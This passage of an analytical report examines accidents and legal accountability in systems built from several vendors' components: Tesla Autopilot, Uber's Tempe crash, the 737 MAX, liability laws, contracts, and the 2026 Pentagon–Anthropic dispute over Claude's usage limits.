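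Airbus is dividing the work more explicitly for the next generation of flight-control computers. Liebherr (2024), a German-Swiss manufacturer, announced that it would supply new computers to run applications that Airbus develops and integrates. The two companies will still have to agree on how many memory errors the software must tolerate.

### Williston and the crossing truck

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving itself on Autopilot along a highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned left across its path. Neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked. The car passed under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, killing Brown.

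Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplied the camera's vision system, and Tesla combined its output with radar data and decided what the car should do. After the crash, Mobileye said that automatic emergency braking of that generation was designed to avoid rear-end collisions, and that its systems would not detect vehicles crossing the road until 2018. Tesla replied that Autopilot was its own design and could brake for other obstacles when the camera and radar agreed. Tesla thought the trailer's high white side had resembled an overhead sign on radar.

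The NTSB found that the system had not been designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so as far as anyone has shown, the camera met its specification. Tesla's owner's manual advised drivers to use the steering function only on limited-access highways, where nobody turns across the traffic. The software did not enforce that advice, although the car could have used its location to determine what kind of road it was on. The failed assumption was that an attentive driver would see whatever the vision system could not. The car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active.

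Tesla could have caught this, because it knew both the system's limits and how drivers were using it. The board listed the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention as the cause. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let Brown disengage from driving for so long. The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

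In September 2016, Mobileye said it had warned Tesla the year before against letting people drive with their hands off the wheel. Tesla replied that Mobileye was really objecting to Tesla's plans to build its own vision system. The two firms had ended their partnership by then, and both had reasons to present the dispute in their own favor. If Mobileye's account is accurate, having a separate supplier gave Tesla a second opinion, but the supplier could do little to make Tesla act on it other than leave.

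Tesla had replaced Mobileye's vision system with its own by 2019, but the hazard remained. In March of that year, another lorry crossed in front of a Tesla on Autopilot, in Delray Beach, Florida. The car again passed under the trailer without braking, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB again criticised the use of Autopilot on a road for which Tesla had not designed it. Two crashes cannot show that the two versions were equally safe, but the second shows that a lorry crossing the car's path was still a danger without the outside supplier.

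### The brakes that Uber switched off

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software.

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. At about 43 miles per hour (19 metres per second), the car could have stopped within about 30 metres by braking hard. But the software classified Herzberg alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

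With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone, to take over. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 15 miles per hour instead of 39.

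The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, with a radar and camera, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radar and Volvo's worked on the same frequency and might have interfered with each other. Volvo's braking module also had no rule for choosing between different commands from two systems. Both interface problems came from adding one firm's product to another's.

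Volvo later simulated the crash for the NTSB with its braking system switched on. It ran 20 simulations, varying Herzberg's movements because nobody knew how she would have reacted to a car that was slowing down. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and a simulation leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. But a moderate error in the model would probably not reverse such one-sided results.

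Volvo's system was in effect a runtime monitor with its own sensors. Uber disabled it, whereas the X-62A fighter trials kept such a monitor in place while developers changed the AI. Volvo's system met its own specification, but the assumption that an attentive human could replace it failed. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber knew that its radars conflicted with Volvo's and could have solved the problem before testing on public roads. After the crash, it moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

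Whether a single vendor would have avoided the accident depends on the vendor. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency brake because it conflicted with Uber's driving software. If Volvo had built the whole car, it would have had to make its own driving software and brake work together, and would have had little reason to switch the brake off. If Uber had built the whole car, the car would not have had Volvo's brake.

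### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are a useful comparison because several firms supplied the parts but one made the important decisions. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, it added MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. When that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it.

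Boeing specified what MCAS had to do, and Collins Aerospace supplied the computer that ran it. Late in development, Boeing increased the tail movement that MCAS could command in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds, and it did not properly consider repeated activations. In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's investigators listed these assumptions and the reliance on one sensor among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

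Suppliers and contractors made mistakes too. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor, which read 21 degrees too high. Boeing had also specified that every MAX should warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but its supplier's display software showed the warning only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional gauge. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. Without the warning, the Lion Air crew and mechanics lacked a clue to the bad sensor.

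None of this would have been fatal if MCAS had compared the two sensors, as it does now, or if Boeing had limited the system's authority. Boeing could have made the same decisions if it had built every part of the aircraft itself. The closest parallel among uncrewed aircraft is the loss of the YFQ-42A in April 2026, where the fault was also in the integrator's own work.

Competition between aircraft makers, rather than between suppliers of modules, did play a part. Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under pressure to catch up with Airbus's A320neo. Boeing wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it. Airlines could easily compare prices and training costs, but they could not see MCAS's hazard assessment. This fits Holmstrom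 and Milgrom's argument that incentives can draw effort towards tasks that are easy to measure.

### What the cases have in common

| Accident | Who made what | Did the parts meet their specifications? | Assumption that failed | Who could have caught it | Would a single vendor have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Northrop Grumman: sensor unit. Airbus: control software | Yes | A faulty unit would not send repeated spikes | Airbus | Probably not |
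| Boeing 787, 2013 | GS Yuasa: battery. Thales: power system. Boeing: aircraft | Specification inadequate; doubts about manufacturing | A short circuit would stay in one cell | Boeing, FAA | Unclear |
| A320, 2025 | Thales: computer. Airbus: aircraft and specifications | Thales says its hardware did | Perhaps that new software would tolerate flipped bits | Probably Airbus | Too early to say |
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | Mobileye: vision. Tesla: car and Autopilot | Apparently yes | The driver would cover the vision system's limits | Tesla | Probably not |
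| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Volvo: car and emergency brake. Uber: driving system | Volvo's brake did; Uber's design was inadequate | The operator could replace the disabled brake | Uber | Only if the vendor kept an independent brake |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Collins: computer. Boeing: MCAS requirements and aircraft | MCAS broadly did; a warning display did not | Pilots would quickly counter a false activation | Boeing, FAA | No |

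In the five cases with a finished investigation, the integrator could have found or removed the hazard without learning a supplier's secrets. Airbus could have tested its software on bad data, and Boeing could have tested the final battery by short-circuiting a cell. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, Uber could have changed a radar frequency, and Boeing could have connected MCAS to a second sensor it already had. This suggests that integrators need time and expertise to question their own assumptions at least as much as they need better access to suppliers' data.

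That judgement benefits from hindsight. An investigator knows which test would have exposed the fault, while an engineer in 1991 had to choose among many possible tests. Investigators may also tend to trace a failure to the integrator because it is responsible for the whole product. If a supplier had kept quiet about a weakness and nobody had found out, the integrator would still look responsible.

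Few of these reports bear on Holmstrom's argument that firms take less care when they share the loss. No investigator showed that a supplier had skimped on safety because it expected another firm to pay, but investigators were looking for technical and organisational causes and rarely examined contracts in enough detail to tell. The clearest harm from mixing suppliers was at Tempe, where a conflict between two firms' products removed a working safeguard. The Navy's drone-boat accidents may have had a similar cause, though no official investigator has published a full account of them.

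### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cannot give an accident rate, because they cover only the flights that went wrong and a rate also requires the number that went right. Nearly every modern airliner contains parts from many firms, so nearly every airliner accident will involve a mixed-vendor aircraft, even if mixing does no harm. If 95 per cent of flying hours are on such aircraft and mixing makes no difference to safety, there is a 74 per cent chance that six randomly chosen accidents will all involve them.

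These six cases were not a random sample either. A search for failures between suppliers will miss accidents in which departments of a single firm misunderstood each other. Outsiders seldom notice such misunderstandings, because one company's internal correspondence is harder to obtain than the documents that two companies exchange.

Investigators also don't report the mismatches that engineers found in time. Suppose one integrator finds 99 out of 100 bad assumptions before delivery and another finds 90. If the second sells a tenth as many aircraft, each could have one accident a year, and their accident reports would look equally bad. To compare them, an analyst would need the number of aircraft and the faults found during integration, which companies usually keep private.

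Accident reports also vary in depth. Investigators can spend three years on a sensor fault that has appeared three times in 128 million hours if it injures people on an airliner. A comparable fault in a car might leave only a police form attributing the crash to the driver. Accident reports are therefore a good source on how a failure can happen and which defences were missing, but a poor one on how common it is.

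### Could robotaxis settle the question?

Driverless taxis seem to offer large numbers of similar trips, which accident reports lack, with some in vehicles from one firm and some in vehicles from several. Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox make both their cars and the software that drives them. Waymo, a sister company of Google, designs its own sensors and software but installs them in cars from other makers, such as Jaguar, so the boundary between suppliers lies between the driving system and the car.

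Waymo has the best public record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025) estimated that its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo produced the study, but regulators receive the company's crash reports and other researchers can check the method. The study is good evidence that one firm's driving system can work safely in another firm's car, but it doesn't show whether Waymo would do better or worse if it also built the car.

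Comparing Waymo with Tesla does not answer that question. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the car to intervene. An employee who prevents crashes makes the software look safer than it is. By that October, Tesla had covered about a quarter of a million miles there, less than half a per cent of the distance in Waymo's study. The cities, speeds and weather also differed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles driven, and Tesla has asked the agency to withhold its descriptions of the crashes.

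More miles would fix some of these problems but not the main one, which is that each company has only one design. If Tesla's cars crash more often than Waymo's, the reason could be that Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It could equally be Waymo's longer experience or its choice of streets. Nobody can separate the effect of mixing suppliers from the other differences between two companies.

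A fairer test would put the same driving software in cars from several makers, including the software's developer. Waymo can do part of this because it is adding vehicles from other manufacturers, and a difference between them would show how much the interface between software and car matters. But Waymo makes no car of its own for comparison. If the developer's own car had one injury crash per million miles and another maker's had 1.2, the test would also need about 430 million miles from each type of car to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Both types would have to drive on similar roads, without major changes to their software.

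## Laws and court cases on who answers for a mixed-vendor system

Even when the cause of an accident is known, it can be hard to decide who should answer for it. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* describes a version of this difficulty in government, the "problem of many hands", where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Mixed-vendor vehicles seem to have the same problem. If a driverless car brakes too late because modules from two firms interpret a time stamp differently, each firm can show that its module met its specification, and the integrator can show that it bought approved parts.

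Thompson thought individuals could still fairly be blamed, although people often take the problem to mean that nobody can. He proposed judging each official by what that person caused and chose, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also argue that philosophers are too quick to announce gaps in individual responsibility. Judging the firms behind the car one by one, the integrator is to blame for joining two modules without finding out what the stamp meant, and either vendor shares the blame if it noticed the ambiguity and kept quiet.

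Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who absorbs the blame for what a technology did, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

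### The operator and the driver

After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors said in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its operator.

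Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road, so the conviction was not obviously unfair. But Vasquez had not disabled Volvo's emergency brake or programmed the one-second delay, and nobody who made those decisions faced charges. Uber alone had made them, so the number of vendors had little to do with who was charged. Criminal law usually requires proof of one person's guilt, which is easier to establish for a driver than for people who made decisions over a series of engineering meetings.

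Civil courts can divide fault between a manufacturer and a driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a Miami jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee.

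The jury valued the harm at $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, for a total of about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

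Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in the summer. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished so heavily for an accident that the jury blamed mainly on the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages only if the court counts just Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cap them at about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensation is far more than the punitive damages the jury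 awarded.

Tesla made both the car and its driving software, so the jury divided the fault between a company and a person, not between vendors. The verdict shows that a designer can be held partly responsible even when a careless human was more at fault, but it is only one verdict. Tesla has settled other fatal Autopilot cases shortly before trial, including one in September 2026 about a car that hit a fire engine, and other manufacturers can learn little from confidential settlements about which design choices cost money.

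### One company named in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids some of this by requiring a responsible company to be named before the vehicle goes on the road. Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or the developer of its software, which answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. The company must have a good reputation and enough money and competence for the role. It can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information the regulator needs.

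The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. That person must still take over when the car signals them to, if it gives enough warning. This protection is the closest current law comes to banning moral crumple zones, though a court may have to decide how much warning is enough.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, an injured person does not have to work out which firm was at fault. The vehicle's insurer pays and can then claim the money back from whoever caused the accident. If a crash injures a cyclist and the planner's vendor and the perception vendor blame each other, the cyclist gets paid while they argue. The insurer, which handles many such claims, has the money and the incentive to find out who was right.

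No hard case has tested this system yet. In June 2025 the government set a target of putting the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. Ministers also have to write the safety principles that vehicles must meet, and the Act requires those principles to aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

International rules are moving the same way. In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to its parent body for adoption. Under the draft, a manufacturer seeking approval must run a safety management system, present a safety case and monitor its vehicles once they are in use. It may buy in any number of modules, but it must defend the whole safety case itself.

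### Any firm in the chain

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets the injured person choose whom to sue. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The maker of a defective vehicle is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that made it defective. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If several firms are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that firm then has to recover the others' shares from them.

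Suppose a cyclist suffers €10 million of harm, and a court would assign 60 per cent of it to the integrator and 40 per cent to a perception vendor that has gone bankrupt. The cyclist can collect the full €10 million from the integrator under the European directive, but only €6 million under Florida's rule. The European rule therefore gives the integrator a strong reason to avoid suppliers that are careless or short of money, and so provides the incentive to inspect them that the economic models required.

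Liability also affects who can compete. An integrator that may have to pay for a start-up's mistakes will prefer a supplier with insurance and a long record. The directive reduces this disadvantage for small software firms by letting an integrator agree not to reclaim its losses from them. Such an agreement makes it easier for a small firm to win its first customer, but gives the firm less reason to be careful.

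A component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in its customer's instructions. In the time-stamp example, a vendor that documented its stamp as the time of output could probably use this defence, leaving the integrator to pay. A vendor that wrote only "time stamp" would be in a weaker position, so the rule gives firms a reason to document their assumptions.

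Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A vendor that keeps its logs secret therefore risks losing the case. But only individuals, not governments or companies, can claim compensation under the directive, so an air force could not use it to recover the cost of a crashed drone.

### When the government wrote the specification

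American military suppliers have a legal defence that carmakers lack. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the helicopter's maker, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so that water pressure held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

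The ruling could mean that nobody has to answer in court for a flaw in an open interface that the government owns. Suppose the Air Force deliberately specifies that position reports carry the time of output, and two firms build to that standard. If that choice later causes a crash, both firms can defend themselves by saying they followed the specification, and injured service members generally cannot sue the government either. If the interface were private and inside one firm's product, no government official would have considered the time stamp, so the defence would be harder to use.

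An ambiguous specification gives less protection because it is imprecise. The duty to warn also helps, but it covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a firm that never tested its module with its rival's would have no known dangers from the combination to warn about.

| Rule | Who answers | What happens to the other firms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | One authorised company, to the regulator; the insurer, to the injured person | The insurer can claim from them | Not yet fully in effect |
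| EU Product Liability Directive | Any liable firm, for the whole loss | They divide the loss afterwards | Does not cover an air force's own losses |
| Florida's division of fault | Each party, for its share | The jury sets their shares | The victim bears a bankrupt firm's share |
| *Boyle* defence | Possibly nobody in court | The defence may cover each of them | Protects a bad design if the government approved it |

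The UK and EU rules are good evidence against the claim that mixing vendors must diffuse accountability. Civil aviation is better evidence because it has a long record of making one company answer for an airliner's whole design. In the Tempe case, accountability failed even though a single firm had made the key decisions.

A law can name the company responsible for an accident, but it cannot identify which module failed. Mixing vendors makes the failed module harder to identify, and a company that pays for an accident without learning the cause may have the same accident again. What the company can find out depends mostly on its contracts.

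### What the contracts have to cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. An integrator might require its software vendor to indemnify it for any accident the software causes, which gives the vendor a reason to take care. But the vendor can't pay more than it has, and vendors usually ask for a cap on the amount. The indemnity also doesn't help if neither side can prove what caused the accident.

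The US government often gives up much of this leverage. Its contracts for expensive equipment commonly include a clause that frees the contractor from paying for government property lost through a defect after the government has accepted the item, except in cases of serious misconduct by the contractor's managers. If such a clause covered a drone that crashed because of faulty mission software, the Air Force would bear most of the loss. In the earlier model of two suppliers and one accident, a supplier in that position does very little extra safety work. The clause exists because suppliers would otherwise add the cost of insuring against a lost jet to their prices.

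Many disputes about cause are settled with logs. Suppose the mission software's log shows that it ordered a turn at 12:00:01.0, and the autopilot's log shows the order arriving at 12:00:01.4. If the two clocks can differ by half a second, nobody can tell whether the message was late. The contracts need to require a common clock and a record of every message on both sides of the interface, and to give the integrator and the buyer the right to read both records.

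The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires a recorder that notes when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. These records help separate the driver's fault from the car's, but they do not show which vendor's module went wrong. Even a single firm's data can be hard to obtain. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find the data the car had recorded around the crash. An expert for the victims' side then recovered them from the car's own computer. Tesla denied having hidden them.

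The right to test also needs to be in writing. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests. The practice goes back to the 1980s, when the researcher David DeWitt published results that made Oracle's database look slow. A similar term in a mission software licence might prevent an air force from showing the integrator one vendor's failures or from openly comparing rival vendors.

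### A vendor that sets limits

Contracts can also bar customers from using a product in ways its vendor considers unsafe, but a buyer with several vendors to choose from can look for one that does not impose such limits. Something like this happened in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude is a language model, not vehicle software, but one of the disputed limits concerned autonomous weapons.

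*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and the government then labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products.

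Anthropic's argument about weapons was largely about safety assurance. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that it based this judgement on its knowledge of how its models fail. Its objection to surveillance was partly about reliability, but also about civil liberties and gaps in the law. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

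The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, not a contractor, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the official who wrote its risk assessment, said that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved and had wanted officers to call the company for permission to make exceptions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued more generally that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a serious concern for an air force, which cannot have its software's terms of use in doubt during a mission.

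The two courts that have ruled disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that the restrictions existed only on paper, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or alter a model once it was installed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version themselves. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

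On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

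In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would. The courts are reviewing the label and have not been asked to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to refuse the limits. Suppose each capable vendor has an 80 per cent chance of insisting on a given safety limit, independently of the others. A buyer then has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding the limit with one possible vendor, 49 per cent with three and 74 per cent with six. Vendors that expect to be replaced may also stop insisting. A cautious buyer also benefits from competition, because it is more likely to find at least one strict vendor among six than among one.

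The vendor is then in the same position as the New York garages that lost customers by failing their cars. However, the Pentagon did more than change suppliers, which would have left Anthropic free to sell to others. The label, as the government first applied it, also barred defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Judge Henderson warned about that power, which a government could also use against a sole supplier. Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without the restrictions.

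A vendor's limit on the use of its product deserves more protection when it is based on what the product can safely do than when it is based on the vendor's view of which lawful operations are right. If an autopilot's maker states that its software is safe only below a certain weight, aviation rules require the aircraft maker to respect that condition or produce new evidence, regardless of which other vendors are bidding. Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons was also a claim about safety, and the Pentagon could have answered it with test results. An elected government has a better claim than a vendor to decide which lawful operations are right. When a regulator sets the limit, as the UK plans to do for self-driving cars, it binds every vendor, so the buyer gains nothing by looking for a more permissive one.
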